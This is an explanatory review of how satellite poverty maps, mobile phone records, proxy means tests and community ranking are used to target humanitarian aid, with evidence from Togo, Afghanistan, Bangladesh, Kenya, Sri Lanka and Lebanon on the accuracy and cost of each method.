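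The map therefore has a value everywhere, but most values are estimates. A finer grid does not necessarily contain more information. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Poverty Mapping* that a map's real resolution is the scale at which its predictions are still accurate.

Satellite images are now plentiful, but survey data are scarce. Tan and colleagues estimate that a DHS survey costs $1.5–2 million per country. An agency that can afford a few extra interviews should spread them over different kinds of terrain. *Mapping on a Budget* (Betti, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) found, in a test on population density in the United States, that map quality correlated more strongly with how well a sample covered the various types of land (rank correlation 0.54) than with the sample's size (0.38).

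### Poverty estimates for refugee areas

National surveys mostly leave out refugees, so a model trained on these surveys may not work around a refugee camp. In September, Ndung'u, Daoud and colleagues tested this for UNHCR in South Sudan, Cameroon and Zambia (*Transfer Learning for Socioeconomic Estimation in Forced-Displacement Settings*, 2026). They compared estimates from a model trained on DHS data from 36 African countries with UNHCR's own surveys. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation between places that a model explains, which has the same formula and scale as the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency used for rivers.

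Without adjustment, the model had an R² near zero or below and placed nearly every area close to the average of its original training data. After the researchers retrained part of it on the UNHCR surveys, R² rose to 0.66 in map cells that touch a camp and 0.41 in other cells. By country, R² was 0.62 in South Sudan, 0.44 in Zambia and 0.28 in Cameroon. The 0.66 figure pools all three countries, so part of it may come from the model distinguishing one country from another.

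Each cell covers about 45 square kilometres, more than most camps, so the estimate mixes refugees with their neighbours and can't show which part of a camp is poorest. The retrained model also pulls its estimates towards the middle, which makes the poorest places look better off than they are. An agency that compared those estimates with a fixed poverty line would leave out some of the places in greatest need.

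Ndung'u and colleagues also applied the model to newer images of South Sudan and estimated that the index fell by 5.9 points between 2023 and 2025. A decline is consistent with the arrival of refugees from Sudan's war, but no later survey has confirmed it. The researchers propose using such estimates to decide where to send assessment teams. This is sensible because the teams would discover a wrong estimate before it affected anyone's aid.

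### Why a high score can mislead

The African map by Pettersson and colleagues has an R² of 0.75, which is near the top for such models. A typical error is still half as large as the typical difference between a place and the average, because √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5. The researchers gave each estimate a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time, and half of these ranges were wider than 28.7 points on the 100-point index. Around the average score, a range that wide runs from homes with basic floors and few possessions to homes with a television and a refrigerator.

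Errors of this size matter most when an agency uses a cutoff to classify neighbourhoods as poor. With the poverty line at 20 points, the model's single best estimates misclassify 20% of the truly poor neighbourhoods as not poor and 13% of the others as poor.

A model can also achieve a high R² largely by distinguishing towns from countryside. Suppose half of a country's neighbourhoods are urban, with an average index of 50, and half are rural, with an average of 20, and the standard deviation within each group is 10. The variance between the groups is 15² = 225 and the variance within them is 10² = 100. A model that only separated towns from villages would have an R² of 225/325, or 0.69, but could not rank any two villages. A model with an R² of 0.75 could explain as little as 19% of the variance within the groups. Bright lights and paved roads make towns easy to recognise, but a relief agency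 usually needs to choose among villages that all look poor, or to find the poor districts of a city.

Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, used satellite and mobile phone data to rank 13,985 local divisions in Sri Lanka. The rank correlation between the map and a census index was 0.85 nationally, 0.76 among rural divisions and 0.52 among urban ones. The model had learned more than the difference between town and countryside, but it was much weaker within towns. All 1,925 divisions that the researchers labelled as poor for training were rural, so the model had no examples of poor urban divisions to learn from.

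### How many of the poorest areas a map would select

Algama and colleagues ranked divisions by predicted poverty, selected as many as a fixed budget would cover, and counted how many were truly among the poorest. An agency that could cover a quarter of the divisions would reach 83% of the poorest quarter by using the combined map, 45% by choosing the divisions that are darkest at night, and 25% by choosing at random. The share was lower with smaller budgets or fewer data sources.

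| Areas to find | Satellite and phone data | Satellite data only | Phone data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 poorest of 331 districts | 86% | 69% | 67% |
| 100 poorest of 13,985 divisions | 55% | 44% | 34% |

"Truly poorest" here means poorest on an index of housing and possessions from the 2012 census. The index identifies only 17 of the 25 districts with the lowest consumption, and the researchers did not measure how many of those 25 the model would find. The satellite and phone data date from 2013, so the results are weak evidence about Sri Lanka after its economic collapse in 2022.

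Selecting areas also misses poor households that live elsewhere, however good the map. If the poorest quarter of areas holds 40% of a country's poor households, a programme that works only there leaves out the other 60%. Togo used a poverty map only as a first step, to choose areas, and then selected people within them. In Bangladesh, selection by area gave weak results.

### Surveying only the doubtful places

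Pettersson and colleagues propose acting on a map only where its estimates are fairly certain. Their method compares each neighbourhood's range with the poverty line. A neighbourhood receives aid if its whole range is below the line and no aid if the whole range is above it. If the line falls inside the range, the agency sends a survey team. With the line at 20 points, the method could classify 69% of neighbourhoods without a visit while holding both kinds of error to 5%.

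They then simulated aid programmes in 17 countries. On average, this method delivered more aid per eligible neighbourhood than surveying everyone or dividing the money equally. However, they set the budget equal to the cost of surveying every neighbourhood, so a full survey would have left no money for aid. An agency whose surveys cost a small part of its budget would gain much less.

The 5% limit also applies only on average, so the wrongly excluded neighbourhoods could all be in one province or be home to one minority. It holds only if the agency sets the ranges with survey data that reflect conditions where it will work. Data from before a war or a mass displacement probably won't.

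### Testing a poverty map before using it

An agency should first test the model on whole regions held out of the training data. If test villages lie next to training villages, the model can score well by reproducing the values of nearby villages. In Sri Lanka, recall for the poorest quarter was 87% when the researchers held out random divisions and 83% when they held out whole districts. When they held out one province at a time, recall ranged from 94% in Western Province to 46% in Northern Province, where much of the civil war took place. An agency planning to work somewhere like Northern Province should expect recall closer to 46% than to the national figure.

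The agency should then measure the overlap for the number of districts its budget can cover. If it can fund 60 districts, it needs to know how many of the 60 poorest the map selects. It also needs to know how many poor people live in them, because a simple count gives a district of 5,000 people the same weight as one of 100,000. The agency should compare the map with cheap alternatives, such as the last census or the judgment of local officials, and repeat the comparison separately for towns and the countryside.

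Finally, it should send people to check a sample that includes areas the map rejected. Suppose a map selects 75 of 300 areas, and teams visit 40 selected and 40 rejected areas, drawn at random. Among those visited, 30 of the selected areas and four of the rejected ones are poor. Scaled up to all 300 areas, this means the map selected about 56 poor areas and missed about 23, a recall of 71%. Because four is a small count, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 90%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the rejected areas, so further visits should go there first.

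## Selecting households from mobile phone records

A poverty map can narrow a programme down to certain areas, but an agency still has to choose among the people who live there. Phone-based targeting does this without visiting anyone. A model estimates how poor each subscriber is from records of their phone use, and the programme pays those estimated to be poorest. The first large programme to use this method was Novissi, a cash programme that Togo's government launched during the COVID-19 lockdowns of 2020. Most of the evidence on the method's accuracy comes from a group of researchers around Emily Aiken and Joshua Blumenstock, who also built the model for Togo.

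### How Novissi chose its rural recipients

Novissi began in April 2020 by paying about 510,000 informal workers, such as street vendors and taxi drivers, in and around the capital, Lomé. The government found their occupations in the voter register. It had no such source for the rural poor, because the last census dated from 2011 and had not asked about wealth. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers worked with the government and GiveDirectly to select rural recipients.

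1. Choose the areas. The researchers averaged a satellite-based wealth map over each of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units, and the government took the 100 poorest.
2. Survey a sample. In September 2020, interviewers phoned subscribers who seemed to live in those cantons and completed 8,915 usable interviews of about 40 minutes. They could not collect full consumption data by phone, so the researchers estimated each person's consumption with a 12-item proxy means test.
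3. Compute features. Togo's two phone companies supplied records for March to September, which the researchers turned into roughly 1,000 numbers per subscriber.
4. Train a model to predict the result of the proxy means test from those numbers.
5. Score every subscriber who had made a call or sent a text in that period.
6. Pay the lowest scores. People registered to vote in the 100 cantons could apply by dialling a code on any mobile phone. Those with an estimated consumption below $1.25 a day, about 29% of subscribers there, received mobile money.

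Women got about $15.50 a month and men about $13. *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) reports 138,589 recipients by August 2021, including people in cantons that the programme added later.

The model estimates consumption by adding up the results of many small decision trees, ŷ = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …, where ŷ is the estimate and x is the list of features. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone makes more than a tenth of their calls at night. Each new tree corrects part of the error left by the earlier ones. The researchers trained the model on some of the surveyed people and tested it on the others, then repeated this with the groups rotated.

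### What the records show about wealth

The phone companies' records show who contacted whom, when, for how long and through which cell tower, as well as data use and mobile money transfers. They do not include what people say or write. The last column gives plausible explanations for the links with wealth, but the model works without these explanations.

| Type of record | Examples of features | Why it may differ with wealth |
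|---|---|---|
| Calls and texts | Number and length of calls, share made at night, number of contacts | Airtime costs money, and traders and employees tend to know more people |
| Cell towers | Where someone calls from, how far they travel | Some regions are poorer, and travel is expensive |
| International calls | Number and total minutes | Relatives abroad may send money |
| Mobile data | Amount used, days of use | It requires a smartphone and a data bundle |
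| Mobile money | Size of transfers, account balance | It records some of the person's cash directly |

The most obvious feature, total spending on calls and texts, says little on its own. In the 2020 survey its correlation with the proxy means test was 0.13, compared with 0.41 for the full model. (The square of a correlation is the share of variation explained, so 0.41 corresponds to 17%.)

Location mattered most to the predictions. *Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data Can Improve the Targeting of Humanitarian Assistance* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the 2022 paper, lists the ten features that the trees used most often. Eight are the number or share of calls that a person makes in a particular prefecture, the unit above the canton. The other two are the average amount of mobile data and the typical length of night-time calls. A model that used only the location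 features still reached a correlation of 0.35. Part of this accuracy is circular, because the model is predicting the result of a proxy means test that itself includes the prefecture.

### How many of the poorest the model found

Novissi could afford to pay 29% of subscribers in the 100 cantons. The researchers therefore counted the poorest 29% as poor and simulated how many of them each method would miss. They repeated the simulation for a hypothetical national programme, using a 2018–19 household survey that had measured consumption.

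| Method | AUC, rural programme | Exclusion error, rural programme | Exclusion error, imaginary national programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 0.70 | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest occupation first (farm workers) | 0.61 | 59% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures first | 0.64 | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons first | 0.59 | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest phone spending first | 0.57 | 68% | 60% |
| Lottery | 0.50 | 70% | 71% |
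| Informal workers first | 0.45 | 78% | 76% |

Among 1,000 rural subscribers, 290 are poor by this definition. The phone model would select 136 of them and miss 154, or about half. Choosing whole prefectures would reach 113, and a lottery about 85. The phone model was therefore the best method the government could have used at the time. These figures leave out everyone without a phone, whom Novissi could not pay by any method.

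Some of the 154 payments that went to people outside the poorest 29% may still have reached poor people. About 87% of the people the model selected were below the international poverty line of $1.90 a day. That share is high mostly because these cantons are poor, since 76% of all subscribers in the survey were also below the line.

Summaries of the result can understate or overstate it. J-PAL's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Togo's Emergency Cash Transfer Program* repeats the 2022 paper's headline figure, a 4–21% cut in exclusion errors compared with choosing recipients by area. The 4% comes from a hypothetical national programme. In the rural programme that ran, the cut was 13% compared with choosing by prefecture and 21% compared with choosing by canton. GiveDirectly, using an early draft of the paper, says that 4,000 to 8,000 more people received aid because of the method.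 The published error rates imply a similar range for the first 60,000 payments, but the budget fixed the number of recipients, so the gain was that more of them came from the poorest group.

A more serious limit is that the rural evaluation compares one estimate with another. The 2020 survey did not measure consumption, so the "truly poor" are those whom a proxy means test would have classified as poor. Nationally, that test explains 48% of the variation in consumption, and a version designed for rural areas explains only 17% there. Among rural households in the 2018–19 survey, which did measure consumption, the phone model had a correlation of 0.44 with the proxy means test but only 0.31 with consumption. If the programme aims to reach the people who consume least, its true exclusion error may well have been higher than 53%.

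The researchers also used the 2018–19 survey to check whether the model ranked women or particular ethnic or religious groups as richer than they were. They found only small differences between groups. Selecting whole areas produced the largest imbalances.

### The test in Afghanistan

*Program targeting with machine learning and mobile phone data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2023) compares a model's choices with an existing list of poor households in Afghanistan, which the researchers in Togo did not have. The list came from a programme that supported 7,500 "ultra-poor" households between 2015 and 2018. Residents ranked the households in their village by wealth. Staff then visited the poorest and accepted those that met at least three of six criteria, such as having no adult man with an income or no productive assets.

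The researchers obtained six months of records from one phone company for 535 households in some of the poorest villages of Balkh province. They trained a model to identify the households that the programme had accepted, and compared it with two survey measures. Each method selected 27% of the households, the share of the sample that was ultra-poor.

| Method | AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records | 0.68 | 42% |
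| Consumption survey | 0.71 | 45% |
| Index of possessions | 0.73 | 49% |
| All three combined | 0.78 | 55% |
| Lottery | 0.50 | 27% |

Each recall figure has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the study can't show whether phone records are worse than a consumption survey or just as good. Combining the sources helped because the households missed using one source overlapped with those missed using another only slightly more than they would by chance.

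The sample makes all these methods look better than they would be in use, because the survey deliberately included far more ultra-poor households than a random sample would. Ultra-poor households made up only about 6% of the population. When the researchers reweighted the data to match the villages and added households without phones, ranking them last for aid, the phone model's recall fell to 12%, compared with 10% for possessions, 15% for consumption and 5% for a lottery. A programme looking for a few extremely poor families among many very poor ones should expect figures closer to these.

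### Four countries compared

*Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, February 2026) applied the same analysis to surveys from four countries. The last column gives the correlation between households' actual scores on an index of possessions and the scores predicted from their phone records.

| Country | Surveyed | Population covered | Correlation for possessions |
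|---|---|---|---|
| Togo | 4,345 | Whole country | 0.59 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 773 | Whole country | 0.44 |
| Malawi | 5,469 | Five largest cities | 0.42 |
| Afghanistan | 528 | Rural households in one province | 0.20 |

The exact values depend on how the researchers build the index and test the model. The 2021 paper reported 0.74 for possessions in Togo, apparently from the same household survey.

The differences between outcomes matter more for relief. The last column shows the square of the highest correlation, which is the share of variation explained in the best case.

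| What the model predicts | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation | Variation explained at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possessions | 0.20 | 0.59 | 35% |
| Multidimensional poverty | 0.29 | 0.57 | 32% |
| Consumption | 0.09 | 0.54 | 29% |
| Mental health | 0.01 | 0.23 | 5% |
| Food security | 0.04 | 0.17 | 3% |
| Income | −0.01 | 0.03 | Under 1% |

Models that used only call records did nearly as well as models that used every kind of record, so the method can work where few people have smartphones or mobile money. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 1,000 to 2,000 people surveyed and more slowly up to at least 4,500. An agency could therefore start a pilot with about 1,000 interviews, although it will need new interviews as the model ages.

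Interviewing more people cannot fully make up for a population in which everyone is similar. Malawi had by far the largest useful sample per type of place, but its results were slightly worse than those from Côte d'Ivoire, where the sample was a seventh the size. In Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, the researchers also trained and tested models on urban or rural people alone. Correlations for possessions fell from 0.44 to 0.60 nationally to 0.33 to 0.51 in towns and 0.32 to 0.37 in the countryside.

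The correlation can be lower in the countryside even if the model's estimates are just as precise there, because possessions vary less. A correlation of 0.59 leaves about 65% of the national variation unexplained. If the typical error is the same size in the countryside but the variance in possessions is only three-quarters of the national figure, the unexplained share rises to 0.65/0.75, or about 87%. The model then explains the remaining 13%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36.

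### Two findings about similar populations

The 2022 paper on Togo concluded that phone-based targeting brings the greatest benefit when the people being assessed are similar. The 2026 study found that it is least accurate for such people, and the researchers advise caution. Both conclusions can be true because the method's advantage over other methods can be largest where its accuracy is lowest.

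When the researchers restricted the 2018–19 Togolese survey to rural households, the phone model's correlation with consumption fell from 0.46 to 0.31. Selection by area also became much less useful, because neighbouring rural cantons are often about equally poor. The phone model found only 2 percentage points more of the poorest than canton selection did in the hypothetical national programme, but 14 points more in the rural programme. The two evaluations used different surveys and different measures of poverty, so they are not exactly comparable, but the phone model's advantage over canton selection also widened among rural households within the national survey.

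The 2022 paper overstates its result when it calls the method "more effective" in the rural programme than it would be nationwide, since its own figures give an AUC of 0.70 for the rural programme and 0.73 nationwide. An agency choosing among families in a camp or a few poor villages may find that selection by phone records is more accurate than its alternatives but still wrong in most individual cases.

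### Lasting poverty and sudden need

Phone records best predict outcomes that change over years, such as possessions, but relief is often meant for people whose circumstances have just changed. A family's phone, contacts and daily routes may stay the same for months after it loses its harvest, as may the traits used in a proxy means test.

Novissi provided an unusually good test of this. Of the 49,083 eligible people who registered between November 2020 and January 2021, the researchers had randomly assigned 27,673 to be paid at once and the other 21,410 to be paid from June. In May, before the second group was paid, interviewers surveyed 9,511 people from both groups. In the 2023 paper on this trial, Aiken and colleagues report that the money led to small but statistically clear gains of 0.06 standard deviations in food security and 0.07 in mental health.

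They then tried to detect the same gains from phone records alone. The estimated effect on food security was practically zero, whether they trained the model on interviews from before or after the payments. In the survey before the programme, phone records had explained 14% of the variation in the proxy means test but only 0.2% of the variation in food security. Using two weeks of records instead of six months, to capture more recent behaviour, did not help.

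Errors in people's answers about hunger can't fully explain this. The researchers also trained a model to identify who had received the cash, which they knew for certain. Without mobile money records, which would have shown the payments directly, the model's AUC was about 0.52, hardly better than guessing. Geography is more likely to be part of the explanation. Poverty, as measured by the proxy means test, was concentrated in particular cantons, which helps a model that relies heavily on location. Food insecurity and distress were spread much more evenly.

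The payments were small, and a severe shock might show up more clearly in phone records. Earlier research has found that phone use changes markedly after disasters. The 2022 paper suggests training a model to recognise people whose consumption has just fallen, but that would require interviews with the same people before and after a shock. The four-country study had only one round of interviews in each country, so it could not test the idea.

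The World Bank's *Mobile phone data for poverty targeting*, a summary by the researchers behind the four-country study, recommends the method for now for finding the chronically poor, including in emergencies that are likely to hit them hardest. This limit is sensible, but it requires the agency to know who is likely to be hit hardest before it uses the model, because the model cannot predict that.

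The assessment of Novissi's first phase depends heavily on this choice. Paying informal workers was worse than a lottery at reaching people in lasting poverty. But the government had chosen these workers because the lockdown stopped them from working, which a proxy means test would not show. The comparison therefore shows that the rule was bad at finding the poorest people, but not that it failed to reach people hurt by the lockdown.

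After a flood or an earthquake, an agency could use phone records more simply, to find people who live in the affected area and pay all of them. Even this works only on a coarse scale. In the 2020 survey, the home prefecture that researchers inferred from phone records matched the person's own answer 70% of the time. The match was considerably worse for cantons, partly because many people were unsure which canton they lived in. An agency that needs to know which side of an embankment a family lives on would still have to ask the family.

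## Comparing ways to select households on accuracy and cost

Togo's phone model missed about half of the poorest rural subscribers. Whether that is a bad result depends on how many the alternatives would have missed among the same people, and how much they would have cost. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) compared phone records, a proxy means test and community ranking in Cox's Bazar, a district in southern Bangladesh that hosts large numbers of Rohingya refugees. They believe this is the first direct comparison of the three methods.

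### Several methods on the same households

In February and March 2023, interviewers listed about 106,000 households in 201 villages. They then asked a random sample of 5,006 households detailed questions about what they consumed. The programme aimed to reach the poorest 21% of households, so "poor" here means the 21% with the lowest consumption per person.

The proxy means test used 45 traits, such as roof material, family size and livestock. The phone model was trained on the same survey, much as in Togo, and used 1,578 features from the records of all four phone companies. For the community ranking, 12 to 25 residents of each neighbourhood met and arranged index cards, one per household, in order along a string. They knew that each household in the poorest 20% would get about $9. Area selection used a deprivation map built partly from satellite data.

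| Method | Recall | AUC | Rank correlation with consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 52% | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Ten-question scorecard | 42% | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Index of possessions | 40% | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Phone records | 32% | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Private ratings by neighbours and the household itself | 31% | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Community ranking | 26% | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Poorest areas first | 24% | 0.55 | 0.09 |
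| Lottery | 21% | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Precision equals recall for every method here. The proxy means test was clearly the best, although it missed nearly half of the poor. The ten-question scorecard deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it found 10 percentage points more of the poor than phone records did. An agency can also use it without a new consumption survey, since a research organisation had already calibrated it on national data.

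The comparison favours the proxy means test in two ways. The household traits it used came from the same interviews as the consumption figures, so they were up to date, whereas the community meetings took place eight months later. The researchers also let the model use answers that people could easily falsify, such as how much cash they had. They describe the result as a best case.

Community ranking was at a disadvantage for different reasons. Residents ranked their neighbours by "socio-economic status", which is broader than consumption, and only within their own neighbourhood, so their rankings could not be used to compare neighbourhoods. When the researchers looked for the poorest 21% within each neighbourhood instead, recall was 43% for the proxy means test, 28% for phone records and 26% for community ranking, which left phone records only two points ahead of community ranking.

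### Whom each method selects

Residents were more likely than the proxy means test or the phone model to select widows and widowers. They may have been using local knowledge, or thought that a widow deserves help even if she consumes as much as her neighbours. If they were applying their own idea of need, some of the choices counted as errors are disagreements with the programme's definition.

The proxy means test tended to select large families, partly because measuring consumption per person makes a family with many small children look poor. But when the researchers gave less weight to children and additional adults, recall barely changed (50% for the proxy means test, 33% for phone records and 28% for community ranking).

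The phone model tended to select households that made few calls and had few social ties. It ranked households without usable phone records last, so they had almost no chance of payment. About 4% of households had no phone. In Cox's Bazar these households were no poorer than others on average, but that may not be true elsewhere. The researchers found no sign that the community meetings systematically left out minorities or isolated families, which is a common worry about this method.

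Combining methods hardly helped. Adding phone records to the proxy means test lowered recall from 52% to 50%, and adding the community ranking gave 51%. Phone records and community ranking together reached 34%, two points more than phone records alone. Combining sources had helped in Afghanistan, where the sources were about equally accurate. In Bangladesh the proxy means test was so much more accurate than the other sources that adding them made little difference.

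### What the extra accuracy costs

Screening means collecting enough information on each household to decide whether it qualifies. Aiken and colleagues simulated a $5 million programme that screens 100,000 households and pays 21,000 of them. The proxy means test costs $1.25 per household screened, plus $6,300 for training and equipment and $46,600 for the consumption survey used to calibrate the formula, for a total of $177,900. The phone model requires the same survey but no home visits, so it costs $46,600.

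The table converts these costs into payments. The costs for community ranking are calculated from the study's figures of $2.33 per household and $19,300 for training and equipment.

| Method | Selection cost | Payment per household | Poor households paid, out of 21,000 | Money that reaches the poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | $177,900 | $229 | 10,920 | $2.5 million |
| Phone records | $46,600 | $236 | 6,720 | $1.6 million |
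| Community ranking | $252,300 | $226 | 5,460 | $1.2 million |
| Lottery | None | $238 | 4,410 | $1.1 million |

Selecting households with a proxy means test instead of phone records costs $131,300 more and reduces each payment by $7. The programme reaches another 4,200 poor households at about $31 each, which is good value when each payment is over $200.

Counting poor households treats someone just above the line as if they gained nothing. To avoid this, Aiken and colleagues estimated the welfare that each household gets from its consumption c:

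U = c^(1 − σ)/(1 − σ).

The number σ sets how much more a dollar is worth to a poorer household. They used σ = 3, which makes an extra dollar worth 1/c³. A dollar then counts eight times as much for someone who lives on $2 a day as for someone who lives on $4. They added up U over all households to get V, and compared each method with an imaginary one that identifies the poorest perfectly and at no cost:

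G = (V with the method − V without the programme)/(V with perfect selection − V without the programme).

In Bangladesh, G was 58.5% for the proxy means test, 45.1% for phone records, 38.8% for community ranking and 32.6% for a lottery. The lottery's G is higher than its 21% recall because payments to households just above the line also have some benefit.

The order was different in Togo, where phone records achieved 68.1% of the possible gain and the proxy means test 65.7%. The simulated programme there also had about $5 million, but it screened 207,000 households and paid 29% of them. Each paid household received $82 with phone records and $78 with the test. The paper gives the test's cost in Togo as $4.00 per household, but its total of $311,650 matches $1.25 per household. At $4.00, each payment would be only about $69, and phone records would have a larger lead.

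The Togo data favour phone records in two ways. The sample covers the whole country instead of one small region, and it excludes every household that the researchers could not match to phone records. In Bangladesh, such households stayed in the test and counted against the method.

### Break-even budgets

This choice depends on the programme's budget divided by the number of households it has to screen. The simulated programme in Bangladesh had $50 per household and the one in Togo about $24. Phone records are the better choice when the budget per household is below the following amounts.

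| Cost of the proxy means test | Accuracy as in Bangladesh | Accuracy as in Togo |
|---|---|---|
| $1.25 per household | $4 per household screened | $31 per household screened |
| $4.00 per household | $15 per household screened | $51 per household screened |

The $4.00 cost of a proxy means test is the median in published studies. An agency can estimate its own budget per household screened by multiplying the payment by the share of households it will pay. If it pays $60 to one household in five, it has about $12 for each household screened. With the accuracy found in Bangladesh, this agency should use phone records if a proxy means test costs $4.00, but should use the test if it costs $1.25.

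The gap in accuracy between the test and phone records explains why the two countries differ so much. In Bangladesh the test's recall was 20 points higher, so it was worth spending 27% to 31% of the budget on it. In the national data for Togo the gap was 13 points (63% against 50%), and the test was worth only 4% to 8% of the budget. If the phone model in Bangladesh had reached a rank correlation of 0.40 instead of 0.23, the break-even budget at a cost of $4.00 would have risen from $15 to $40. A higher σ gives more weight to mistakes about the very poorest, which favours the test, at least in Togo.

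Aiken and colleagues also compared these limits with the cash assistance budgets of 95 governments. Under both sets of assumptions, the proxy means test was better in 66 countries and phone records were better in ten, including Somalia, Madagascar and Myanmar. In the other 19, the better method depended on which country's accuracy figures they used. The researchers divided each national budget among all households, but a relief agency usually screens only the districts where it works, so its budget per household may be much higher.

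The calculation leaves out several costs. The $46,600 for phone records seems to exclude the researchers' time, and nobody has priced the months of negotiation that phone companies may require. Counting the time residents spend in interviews and meetings, valued at local wages, would add about 9% to the cost of the proxy means test and 94% to the cost of community ranking.

Home visits are a larger omission. In Cox's Bazar, interviewers collected the phone numbers door to door, in the same 15-minute census that produced the $1.25 estimate. An agency that has to visit every home anyway, to register people and ask for consent, could fill in a scorecard on the same visit, so phone records would save it very little. Phone records save the most where people can register by phone, as in Togo.

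Reusing a list makes the proxy means test cheaper, but earlier work by some of the same researchers estimates that the list's accuracy falls by about 9 percentage points a year. If that applied in Bangladesh, recall would fall from 52% to 34% in two years, hardly better than recall with new phone records. Phone models also become less accurate over time, so an agency has to pay for new interviews with either method.

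### The cash that people in Cox's Bazar received

The $229 and $236 payments were only simulated. In early 2024 GiveDirectly used the phone model to choose 22,000 households and paid them about $300 each. It also helped fund the study, whose main result goes against that method. Separately, 4,733 households received the $9 payments that followed the community meetings.

In October 2024, interviewers asked 1,100 households about both programmes. About 58% were satisfied with how the community meetings had chosen recipients, compared with 32% for the phone model. The gap was wider on fairness, with 79% calling the meetings fair and 45% the phone model. In most of the sampled comments on the phone programme, people said they didn't know how recipients had been chosen.

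This is weak evidence about the methods themselves, because the programme had explained almost nothing about the phone model and the two payments differed greatly in size and timing. People who had received the $300 preferred the phone model. Elsewhere, randomised comparisons of community ranking with proxy means tests have had mixed results. Residents were happier with community ranking in Indonesia, but in Niger they were more likely to see the proxy means test as legitimate.

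### The poorest, the hardest hit or those who would gain most

So far the aim has been to find the households that consume least. A relief agency may instead want to help those who lost most in a disaster, or those whose lives the money would improve most. In this invented example, the agency can pay only one of three families after a flood. The figures are consumption per person per day, and the last column is an average over the following years.

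| Family | Before the flood | After it, without aid | After it, with aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, an elderly couple | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.25 |
| B, whose house washed away | $3.00 | $1.50 | $1.80 |
| C, who could restock a market stall | $2.00 | $2.00 | $3.00 |

Family A is the poorest, B lost the most and C would gain the most. The welfare formula can weigh poverty against gain, but the result depends on σ. With σ = 3, helping A adds more welfare than helping C (0.18 units compared with 0.07). With σ = 1, where the formula becomes the logarithm of consumption, helping C adds more (0.41 compared with 0.22 for A). No value of σ puts B first, because the formula doesn't include what a family used to have, so an agency that wants to compensate for losses has to measure them.

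*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) tested how often the poorest households are also those that gain most from cash aid. It used data on 4,749 households eligible for an NGO's cash programme in rural Kenya, which had randomly varied who was paid and when. A machine-learning method used each household's visible traits to predict how much it would consume without the cash and how much the cash would raise its consumption.

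The half of households predicted to be poorest consumed 45% less per person than the half predicted to gain most, but the cash raised consumption 64% more in the second group than in the first. Households headed by middle-aged adults tended to gain most, while those headed by the young and the old tended to be poorest. Haushofer and colleagues (2025) conclude that selecting households only by poverty is unattractive there unless the decision-maker has an extremely strong preference for redistribution.

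This result should be applied to relief with caution. Everyone in the sample had already qualified as poor, and part of the gain came from opportunities to invest, which a family in a camp may not have. On an index of food security, however, the poorest households seemed to gain more than the others. Haushofer and colleagues suspect that this is partly an artefact, because every household got the same sum and the index reflects food per person, so larger families show smaller gains. When they looked at a household's total food consumption, the trade-off returned. Niehaus co-founded GiveDirectly, which has an interest in how agencies target cash.

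Predicting gains is harder than predicting poverty because the model needs data from a past trial of the same kind of aid. Simpler regression models in the Kenyan study chose households that gained much less than predicted. *Cash versus Kind* (2021) used a similar method in Rwanda to predict which households would do better with cash and which with a child nutrition programme. The households that gained most on one outcome often differed from those that gained most on another. Matching households to a type of aid therefore looked promising for a single narrow goal but brought only modest gains in overall welfare.

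### Scoring families when aid is cut

UNHCR scores refugee families in Jordan with a vulnerability framework, and WFP is still moving from aid based on people's status to aid based on measured vulnerability. The strongest test of such scores in a relief programme took place in Lebanon, among Lebanese citizens rather than refugees. In January 2024 WFP had to cut the number of households receiving its food parcels from 58,501 to 25,160. Baliki, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Humanitarian Aid in Crisis*, randomly divided the households into four groups and used a different method in each to decide which households would keep receiving parcels.

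Three of the methods were proxy means tests. One predicted spending per person, another the Food Consumption Score, and the third an index that combines both with a family's ability to cope with shocks. The fourth method scored households on criteria that 28 local experts and practitioners had picked, and did not predict any one outcome.

For 61% of households, the choice of method decided whether they kept their parcels. Average food security and wellbeing were similar in all four groups, but these averages can obscure effects on individual families. Each average includes both families who kept their parcels and families who lost them, and each group received about the same amount of aid, so one family's gain could offset another's loss. The experts' points still did worse, because they cut off more families with few possessions and led to more appeals.

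Six months after the cut, families without parcels ate less well, borrowed more and were less satisfied with their lives than comparable families who still received them. The economic harm was greatest among the families that most of the methods rated as vulnerable. Basic food aid may therefore make the most difference to the poorest, so the trade-off found in Kenya may be weaker here. Results after a year are less clear because 74% of the families who had lost their parcels received emergency cash during the war in late 2024.

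Baliki and colleagues recommend combining methods and giving priority to families that several methods identify. Part of their evidence is that 62% of excluded families appealed when the three other methods would have kept them, compared with 50% when no method would have. The difference is small, and appeals measure need only indirectly. The Bangladesh study tested combinations against measured consumption and found no benefit. Their proposal for Lebanon makes more sense if the aim is to find families in trouble in several ways at once, which none of those scores measures alone.

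### Paying everyone in an affected area

An agency can also skip household selection and pay everyone in the places hit hardest. When the war in Lebanon escalated in September 2024, WFP chose areas by the intensity of the conflict and the number of displaced people. By October it was paying households in those areas that did not already receive food from WFP, up to $145 for a family of six. It could hardly have completed a new household survey in a month.

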